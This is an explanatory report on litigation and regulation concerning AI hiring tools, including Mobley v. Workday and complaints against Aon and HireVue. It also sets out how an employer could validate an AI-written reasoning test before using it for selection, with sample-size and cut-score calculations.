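Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was never his prospective employer, so he needed a legal theory under which a software vendor could be liable.

The court rejected the plaintiff's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. In July 2024, however, the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. That conclusion relied heavily on how much of the decision the software appeared to automate, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The EEOC had supported the agent theory, and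 Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) suggests that the court partly wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the software discriminated.

On 16 May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over, so that lawyers could notify them and invite them to join the age claim. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that courts examine the group more closely after both sides have exchanged evidence, when employers typically ask them to break it up.

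Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over unequal effects. Two federal appeals courts had already read the law that way. HR Dive (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026 and let the age claim proceed. The same claim would probably fail in Chicago or Atlanta, where those appeals courts' rulings apply. Lin dismissed the claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them.

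In the next ruling, on 29 May, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused the applicants' request for data from Workday's bias tests of its software. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it. Workday had mentioned the tests in a published fact sheet, but that did not waive the privilege. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that Beeler would not make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records either, because Workday had no right to demand them from the customers. Some employers the applicants approached had told them to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

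On 22 June Lin allowed the rewritten California claims to go ahead. The applicants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California, and Lin found this a sufficient connection to the state. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, whether or not the employer is liable. Maatman and colleagues conclude that a vendor based in California could therefore face claims from applicants who live elsewhere. Lin also allowed the disability claim, but dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff who had not asked permission to add it.

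In September the applicants asked to sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. The May ruling may partly explain that gap, since it left the applicants to collect records from one employer at a time.

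Workday also points out, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Most applications end that way at any employer, so the comparison cannot show whether the features made rejection more likely for older people.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday calls the claims false and says its customers control their own hiring, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

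### What would carry over to a reasoning test

*Mobley* concerns application screening, and none of the three disputed features requires applicants to solve problems, as a reasoning test would. One compares a résumé with a job advert, another measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters.

The agent theory could still apply to a test publisher, depending on who controls the cut score. A publisher that recommends a cut score and whose system rejects everyone below it is doing much of what Workday allegedly did. If Leila's publisher only reports that she got 12 right, and the firm chose 13 as the cut, the publisher has a better argument that the firm made the decision.

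Some factual disputes would be easier to settle, because Leila knows she took a test and a database holds her score. But the contract between the firm and the publisher may determine who has to produce everyone else's scores. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate access to that data, and to the results of any bias testing, before they sign.

The privilege ruling probably does not let a publisher withhold its ordinary validation studies. Beeler relied on Workday's statement that it had tested for bias to get legal advice and not for business purposes. A publisher that checks its items for bias to build a better product would have trouble making the same claim. But it could hire lawyers to run a second, more thorough analysis and keep that one private.

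The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, allege that Eightfold compiled profiles of applicants and scored them without adequate disclosure. They rely partly on consumer-reporting law, which gives people a right to see and dispute reports about them. If courts accepted that argument and extended it to tests, applicants could challenge a score without first proving unequal pass rates. According to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, the plaintiff in *Harper v. Sirius XM* alleges that the employer's AI-powered applicant tracking system perpetuated racial bias.

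### Complaints about AI-scored tests and interviews

The complaint closest to Leila's situation is the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) May 2024 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. It accused Aon, a large consultancy that sells hiring assessments, of deceptively marketing three products as free of bias: a game-like test of cognitive ability called gridChallenge, a personality test and an AI-scored video interview. The ACLU alleged that these products were likely to screen out people because of race or disability. It also filed discrimination charges with the EEOC against Aon and an employer on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant. Aon replied that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines and that clients use them alongside other checks.

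In March 2025 the ACLU of Colorado and other lawyers filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and the assessment vendor HireVue. A deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit had applied for a promotion that required a HireVue video interview. Intuit allegedly refused her request for human captioning. She was rejected and advised to practise active listening. Intuit denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used an AI assessment in that interview. The company in *Mobley* also disputes that AI scored the applicant, and applicants can rarely check whether it did.

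Neither complaint appears to have led to a public finding. EEOC charges are confidential, and the agency no longer pursues disparate-impact claims. That policy would not end a claim that an employer refused to provide captions for a disabled person, because such a claim does not depend on group statistics.

In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue's use of facial analysis in video interviews. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had dropped the feature, saying the analysis added little to its predictions.

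### The rules compared

This table includes three sets of rules that have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Trigger | Test or notice required | Groups covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | A tool's score or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a hiring or promotion decision | Independent bias audit every year, published summary, ten business days' notice | Sex, race and ethnicity | Up to $500, then $500 to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
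| Illinois Human Rights Act (AI rules since January 2026) | Employer uses AI in an employment decision | Notice, but no test | All groups the Act protects | The Act's usual remedies for discrimination |
| California civil rights rules (since October 2025) | Employer uses an automated system in an employment decision | No test, but evidence of bias testing can count in a dispute | All groups that state employment law protects | The usual remedies for discrimination |
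| California privacy rules (from 1 January 2027) | Larger business uses a tool to decide without real human involvement | Notice before use, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | Everyone | Fines under the state's privacy law |
| Colorado (from 1 January 2027) | A tool's output affects a decision about a job or education | Notice before use, explanation within 30 days of a rejection, human review on request, but no test | Everyone | Up to $20,000 per violation |
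| EU AI Act (from 2 December 2027) | AI evaluates job applicants or decides admission | Risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment | Everyone, with checks for bias that EU law prohibits | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Leila's test would probably fall outside New York's, Illinois's and the EU's rules, because the software only counts right answers. New York's regulations cover tools for which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. The Illinois and EU definitions of AI require a system to infer how to produce its output. The rules would cover the two games that Leutner and colleagues studied, because a statistical model set their weights. They would also cover software that scores written explanations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026)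 includes AI that scores applicants' written or spoken answers in an online assessment among its high-risk examples, and having a person review the output does not by itself change the classification.

The draft treats AI tools for admission, exam grading and course placement in much the same way. It would exempt a tool that only checks a teacher's exam for errors and ambiguous wording, partly because the tool does not change the exam's difficulty. An AI model that estimates how difficult each question on an admissions test is would be harder to exempt on that ground.

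The EU's duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them by 16 months (Lewis Silkin, 2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready.

Colorado's law is broader and probably covers Leila's test. It applies to any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output such as a score, but it excludes calculators and similar clerical tools. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The new law drops the earlier one's requirements for impact assessments and annual reviews of AI tools, according to Argento, Gordon and Wang in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, according to Davis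 Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's law is also the clearest on who is liable when an employer buys a test from a vendor. The vendor is liable for unlawful discrimination if the employer used the test as the vendor intended or marketed it, and the employer is liable if it used the test in some other way. A publisher that sold a logic test for choosing software engineers would therefore have a good defence if an accountancy firm used it on trainees. The law also voids most contract terms that shift one side's liability onto the other.

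If Leila were rejected in Colorado, she could ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She could have wrong personal data corrected, but not a score, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A reviewer who only recounted her answers would get 12 again, so she would have to explain the arrow herself, and the reviewer would have to be willing to consider it.

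California's privacy rules normally require an employer that leaves a decision to software to offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person. The employer is exempt if it uses the software solely to assess ability for hiring or admission, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This gives employers an incentive to gather evidence that a test is valid, since that evidence could save them the cost of running an opt-out or appeal process.

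### What an audit by race and sex would miss

Suppose the firm opens a New York office and uses software that weights the items in a way that brings the test under the city's law. An auditor examines the results of 1,000 applicants. In both sexes and every racial group, one person in five has never seen the arrow. Half of those who know it pass. Not knowing it lowers the others' scores by about one standard deviation, so 16% of them pass.

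| Applicants | Number | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 216 | 43% |
| Women | 500 | 216 | 43% |
| Know the notation | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| New to the notation | 200 | 32 | 16% |

The audit would compare the first two rows, then racial groups, and report a ratio of 1.00 each time. The law does not require the ratio between the last two rows, which is 0.32, or any comparison by schooling or first language. An audit by ethnicity might pick up part of a language effect, because ethnicity and first language overlap, but the ratio would not show that slow reading was the cause.

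The other rules would not address this problem either, unless the people affected shared a protected characteristic. The EU's documentation duties might lead a developer to ask who took part in its trials, but they do not specifically mention familiarity with a format.

New York's method can also make a test look fairer than it is in use. For tools that produce scores, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the median, regardless of the employer's cut score. For the games that Leutner and colleagues studied, the ratio of Black to White pass rates would be about 0.86 at the median, but 0.72 for an employer that passed only the top tenth of White applicants.

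### Compliance and the cost of auditing

Weak enforcement has given New York City's AI hiring law little chance to work. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city found one breach, while state auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city also misrouted complaints and struggled to identify employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

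In the independent 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use a covered tool. But the law leaves employers to judge whether their tools are covered. If an employer decides that its tool is not covered because managers give the score little weight, it can publish nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was right.

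Business groups argue that such rules cost a lot and achieve little. Crenshaw (2026) makes part of this case for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He writes that Colorado's draft rules go beyond the statute and include requirements that businesses cannot carry out, and that the state has not published an estimate of compliance costs. He wants at least a year between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but its complaint about the missing estimate is reasonable.

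The argument that audits do not improve tests applies most strongly to New York City's law, which sets no minimum ratio and requires no evidence of validity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50, change nothing and still comply. But rejected applicants could then use that figure in a disparate-impact claim, and the threat of a claim might do more to improve the test than the audit itself. Too few employers have published results to show whether it does.

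The *Mobley* ruling on evidence gives companies a reason to keep their testing private. Maatman and colleagues, who represent employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct bias testing so that the results stay privileged. Connecticut's new law gives companies a reason to disclose their testing, because the state's human rights commission may give weight to anti-bias testing when it considers a claim. But Beeler protected Workday's data partly because the company had never submitted it to a regulator, so a vendor that showed its results to Connecticut's commission might find it harder to withhold them from applicants in California.

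## What to establish before a test is used for selection

An employer could comply with most of these laws without finding out whether its test picks better staff. Suppose an American insurer wants to screen applicants for jobs as analysts, who decide which claims need investigating. It has 400 analysts, gets 2,000 applications a year and hires 60 people. A vendor offers a 20-item logic test. An AI model writes the items, many of which use arrows, and software scores both the multiple-choice answers and a short written explanation. The insurer can keep hiring by CV and interview for now while it collects evidence about the test, before it rejects anyone because of a score.

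### What the professional documents ask

American test makers work from two main documents. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, they have done so jointly since 1966 and made the current 2014 edition free to read in 2021. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology wrote the fifth edition of its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* to be consistent with the 2014 Standards. Neither document is law, though the California State Personnel Board notes that courts have deferred to the Principles in employment cases.

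In both documents, validity applies to a particular use of a test, so the insurer learns little from a vendor's claim that its test "is valid" unless the vendor also specifies the job and the decision.

The Standards date from 2014 and the Principles from 2018, so neither specifically covers items written by a language model. SIOP (2024) holds that the Principles still apply to AI and game-based tests. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, reports that SIOP's 2023 recommendations call for AI-based assessments to get the same scrutiny as older tests for validity, consistency, job relevance, fairness and documentation. On that view, an item written by AI needs the same trial as one written by a psychologist.

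The older documents suit a test whose items stay the same for years, but this vendor's model can write new ones every month. None of the guidance specifies how many items must change, or how much a scoring model must change, before a test counts as new. A committee is revising the Standards. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced its members, and the committee has since invited comments on major changes to the chapters on test development, administration and scoring.

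### Whether the job needs the reasoning and the notation

A job analysis starts with a list of the analysts' tasks. Analysts and their managers rate how often each task comes up and how much harm a mistake would do, and a psychologist links the important tasks to the abilities they require. One important task at the insurer might involve deduction from rules written in English, such as "if the policy is under 30 days old and the claim is over $5,000, refer it".

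The insurer should ask about notation separately. If it asks 50 randomly chosen analysts and none has used logical symbols at work in the past month, the true share is probably below 6%. (After zero cases, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at three divided by the number of people asked.)

If the claims software applies the rules and analysts mostly phone customers, the project should end here. If analysts need deduction but not symbols, or learn the symbols in their first week, the test should not use arrows.

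The insurer also has to know that the AI model's answer key is right, and checking a sample isn't enough. If a logician checks 60 of 200 items and finds no errors, up to 5% of the items could still have a wrong key, which is one item in a typical 20-item test. Two people should solve every item without seeing the key, and the vendor should rewrite any item where either person's answer differs from it. Calibrating the items on people like the applicants is worthwhile only after that.

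### A trial of symbols against words

A firm that has decided its analysts don't need arrows could delete them from the test. A trial is still useful, because the longer English sentences that replace them might slow second-language readers, and because the vendor may insist that the arrows don't lower anyone's score.

In the simplest design, each applicant gets one of the two versions at random. The number of people needed per version is:

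n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance (the statistical power) of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

Sixteen newcomers per version would be enough to detect a penalty of a whole standard deviation. But a penalty of one mark out of 20 can decide an application. With a standard deviation of four marks, that is a d of 0.25, and detecting it takes about 251 newcomers per version. The insurer also needs to show that arrows lower newcomers' scores more than everyone else's. If one applicant in five is a newcomer, that comparison takes about 314 newcomers per version, or 3,140 applicants in all. The insurer would need more than a year and a half to test that many.

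Giving each applicant half the items in each form takes far fewer people. Assuming a reliability of 0.8, about 126 newcomers among 630 applicants would be enough, and the insurer could finish in four months.

The trial scores shouldn't affect anyone's application, and applicants should know that. Some will then try less hard, which weakens the trial, but using an unproven test to select people would be worse.

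The insurer should write down its decision rule before it sees any data. If newcomers lose a mark or more from the symbols, relative to other applicants, the insurer should remove the symbols. If second-language readers lose that much from the wording, the vendor should shorten the sentences and test them again. If the range of plausible penalties includes both zero and one mark, the trial is inconclusive and needs more people.

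### Practice for everyone

Under the 2014 Standards, if any test taker can get information about a test beforehand, it should be available free to all of them. The insurer could post two full practice tests with explanations and repeat the main points on screen before the timed test begins.

The insurer should then check who practises. To detect a difference between 80% of experienced applicants practising and 70% of newcomers, it would need about 290 people in each group. It gets around 400 newcomers a year, so one year is enough. If it finds a gap that size, it should make practice part of the test session. If practice raises average scores by several marks, the norms from people who hadn't practised no longer apply, and the insurer has to collect new ones before it sets a cut score.

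### Whether scores predict the work

For the criterion study, the insurer gives the test to everyone it hires over some period, keeps the scores away from managers, and compares them with later performance. The number of people needed to detect a correlation r with 80% power is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.2, z is 0.203 and n is 194. The table applies this formula and its extensions to the insurer.

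| Question | People needed | Years at 60 hires a year |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test predict at all, if the true correlation is 0.30? | 85 | 1.4 |
| The same, if it is 0.20 | 194 | 3.2 |
| The same, if it is 0.168 | 276 | 4.6 |
| Does a work sample (0.30) predict better than the test (0.20)? | 720 | 12 |
| Does the test predict less well in one group (0.24) than in another (0.33)? | 1,636 in each group | 55 |

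Cucina and Hayes report an average uncorrected correlation of 0.168 for logic-based tests, so a sample of 276 is the sensible target. The work-sample row assumes that the same people take both measures and that the two correlate at 0.5. The last row uses Berry's averages for Black samples and for White and Asian samples, and assumes that hires are split evenly between two groups. No single employer of this size will be able to answer the question in that row.

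The insurer can get an answer in weeks by testing 276 of its current analysts. But they have less reason than applicants to try hard, and they have years of experience. The Supreme Court found the study in *Albemarle* unconvincing partly because it tested experienced workers. A study of current staff therefore works better as an inexpensive first check. If the test looks hopeless at that stage, the insurer saves nearly five years.

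A sample large enough to detect a correlation can still be too small to estimate it precisely. If 194 people produce a correlation of exactly 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.33, so the test could be nearly useless or rather good. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,400 people.

Because small studies are this imprecise, a disappointing result rarely proves that a test is worthless. The insurer therefore needs a rule that requires evidence that the test works. It could refuse to reject anyone on the scores until the interval excludes zero, and abandon the test if the correlation in a sample of 276 people is below 0.05. If the true correlation were 0.168, a result that low would occur only about 2% of the time.

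The insurer should separately check whether adding the written explanation's score to the multiple-choice score improves the prediction. If it does not, the insurer should drop the written explanation, because scoring it is the riskiest use of machine scoring in the product.

### Comparing alternatives

In a work sample for this job, applicants might read a page of claims rules and decide which of 15 claims to refer. To compare it with the logic test, the insurer would give both to the same applicants.

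Suppose the gap between two ethnic groups is 0.3 standard deviations narrower on the work sample, and scores on the two measures correlate at 0.5. Testing about 100 applicants from the smaller group and 800 from the larger would be enough to detect that difference. The insurer might test that many within a year, but learning which measure predicts performance better would take 12 years.

So the insurer will have to choose when it knows the gaps but can only guess at the difference in validity. Published averages can help with that guess. In past research, work samples have predicted performance at least as well as ability tests, so a clearly narrower gap on the work sample should be enough reason to replace the logic test. If the gaps are the same, the insurer should use the cheaper measure. An unstructured chat with a manager might also narrow the gap, but the insurer would have no comparable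 reason to think it predicts performance well.

### Setting the cut score

Many employers set a cut score based on how many people they can interview. This is an honest way to limit interviews, but the resulting score doesn't mark the point below which people can't do the job.

To find that point, the insurer could ask ten experienced analysts to act as judges. Each would imagine a colleague who is only just good enough and estimate, item by item, the chance that this person would answer correctly. The sum of those chances is the judge's cut score. If the ten cut scores have a standard deviation of two marks, their average has a standard error of about 0.6 (2/√10). Judges are often poor at guessing how hard items are, so they should see real results before they finalize their estimates.

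The insurer can check the proposed cut by testing people whose work it already knows. If 30 of 100 analysts with good records score below the cut, between 21% and 39% of all its good analysts probably would too, and the cut is too high. Duke Power's tests had this flaw, since workers who had never passed them were already doing the jobs well.

Even when the cut score is right, random error causes some applicants who should pass to fail. With a standard deviation of four marks and a reliability of 0.8, a typical score is off by 1.8 marks, and an applicant whose true level is one mark above the cut would fail about 29% of the time. If the insurer can't tolerate that failure rate, it should let people near the cut take a second version, or lengthen the test.

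### When the items or the scoring model change

A validation study evaluates the version of the test that its participants took. Within months, the vendor may replace half the items and switch to a newer scoring model. Keeping the original model isn't always possible, because AI companies retire old models.

An insurer that has kept old answers can check a change of scoring model with a fairly small sample. It scores the same answers with both models and compares the averages for each group. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, about 157 answers per group are enough to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. Comparing one year's applicants with the next year's would take about 1,570 per group. If the new model shifts scores against any group by that much, the vendor should return to the old model, or to human raters, until someone has explained the shift.

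New items need to be calibrated on people, and some applicants should take both old and new items so the insurer can check whether the two sets rank people similarly. If they don't, the earlier criterion study no longer applies to the test.

The job and the applicants can change too. Average scores on the tests that Dabdoub and Pool studied barely changed after ChatGPT's release, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cautions that stable averages can't rule out a change in what the scores measure or in what counts as good performance. An employer of this size could reasonably run a new criterion study about every five years, or sooner if analysts start using AI to apply the rules.

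The vendor contract should require advance notice of every change to the items or the model. It should also require documentation, data retention and cooperation with audits, as Cara Crotty, an employment lawyer quoted by SHRM, recommends.

### The objection that this costs too much

Most employers will never do all this. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel makes the strongest case that they shouldn't have to in its June 2026 opinion. It notes that a criterion study lacking even one of the Uniform Guidelines' 34 "essential" items counts as incomplete unless the employer can justify the omission. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer and describes a popular 192-page guide to them. An employer that pays for a study may then have to pay for a lawsuit over whether the study was good enough. The office adds that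 such demands discourage employers from trying new ways of hiring.

The Guidelines require no validity study where a test has no adverse impact, but the office points out that an employer often won't know whether there is an impact until it has analysed the results.

The objection is even stronger for small firms than the office suggests. Suppose the whole sequence costs $100,000 over five years. The insurer would spend about $330 per hire, while a firm that hires five analysts a year would spend $4,000. The smaller firm would still not have an answer, because it would need 39 years to hire 194 people, even with simpler paperwork.

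But a firm's inability to find out whether its test works is no reason for the law to presume the test valid. The firm has no better grounds for trusting the test than a firm that hasn't checked. And counting pass rates by group to see whether there is an adverse impact takes only an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

Lynn Clements of Berkshire Associates, a consultancy, told SHRM that even under the department's interpretation, employers must be able to show a legitimate business reason for using a test with a disparate impact, and that validation is still the strongest way to show this. She also expects plaintiffs' lawyers to challenge tests whose evidence is weak or out of date. Consultancies benefit from advice to validate tests, but it's hard to see what other evidence an employer would bring to court.

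### Cheaper evidence

Small employers can pool their data. Ten insurers with 28 new analysts each would have 280 people, enough to evaluate a logic-based test of average validity. The insurers would have to agree on one measure of performance and compare each analyst only with colleagues at the same firm, since some managers rate more generously than others. The result would be an average across the firms, and the test's validity at any one firm could be well above or below it.

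An employer can also use evidence from a similar job elsewhere, which psychologists call transporting validity. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines, the borrowed study must be sound, and job analyses must show that people in both jobs do substantially the same main tasks. The Principles, a professional document, are less strict and accept that the accumulated research on a type of test is sometimes enough without a local study.

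For conventional reasoning tests the Principles have the better of this, because one study of 60 people is a much poorer guide than hundreds of earlier studies. A small local study can still adjust the borrowed figure, here Sackett and colleagues' 0.31 with its standard deviation of 0.14 across settings. Suppose the insurer's first 60 hires give a correlation of 0.10 after correction for unreliable ratings, with a standard error of about 0.17. Weighting each figure by one over its squared error gives:

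(0.31/0.14² + 0.10/0.17²) / (1/0.14² + 1/0.17²) = 0.23

The insurer would lower its expectations by about a quarter, which is a sensible response to one weak result.

Transporting validity evidence works less well for the AI-written test, because the 0.31 comes from conventional tests. If the vendor's evidence comes from last year's items and scoring model, the insurer needs proof that the current version ranks people in nearly the same order as last year's. The vendor is best placed to provide this, since it can spread the cost of one study across all its customers.

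A simpler test needs less evidence. If the insurer keeps 20 worded items with a fixed answer key and reuses them until they leak, it has no scoring model to monitor and far fewer items to calibrate, but it gives up the written explanations and the new items each month. Leaks are a serious problem for unsupervised tests, so this design suits employers who can test people on site.

The work sample may be the best choice for the firm that hires five people a year. If the exercise closely matches what analysts do, the firm can defend it with content evidence, which requires a careful job analysis but not data from hundreds of employees. Using written rules to decide which claims to refer requires deduction in plain language, so the exercise would test much the same reasoning as the vendor's product.

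Work samples can also reward familiarity with terms instead of reasoning. Someone who has temped at an insurer will have an advantage over an equally good reasoner from another industry who doesn't know what "subrogation" means. Before using the scores to turn anyone down, the firm should define every insurance term on the page or remove it, and try the exercise on a few people who have never worked in insurance.
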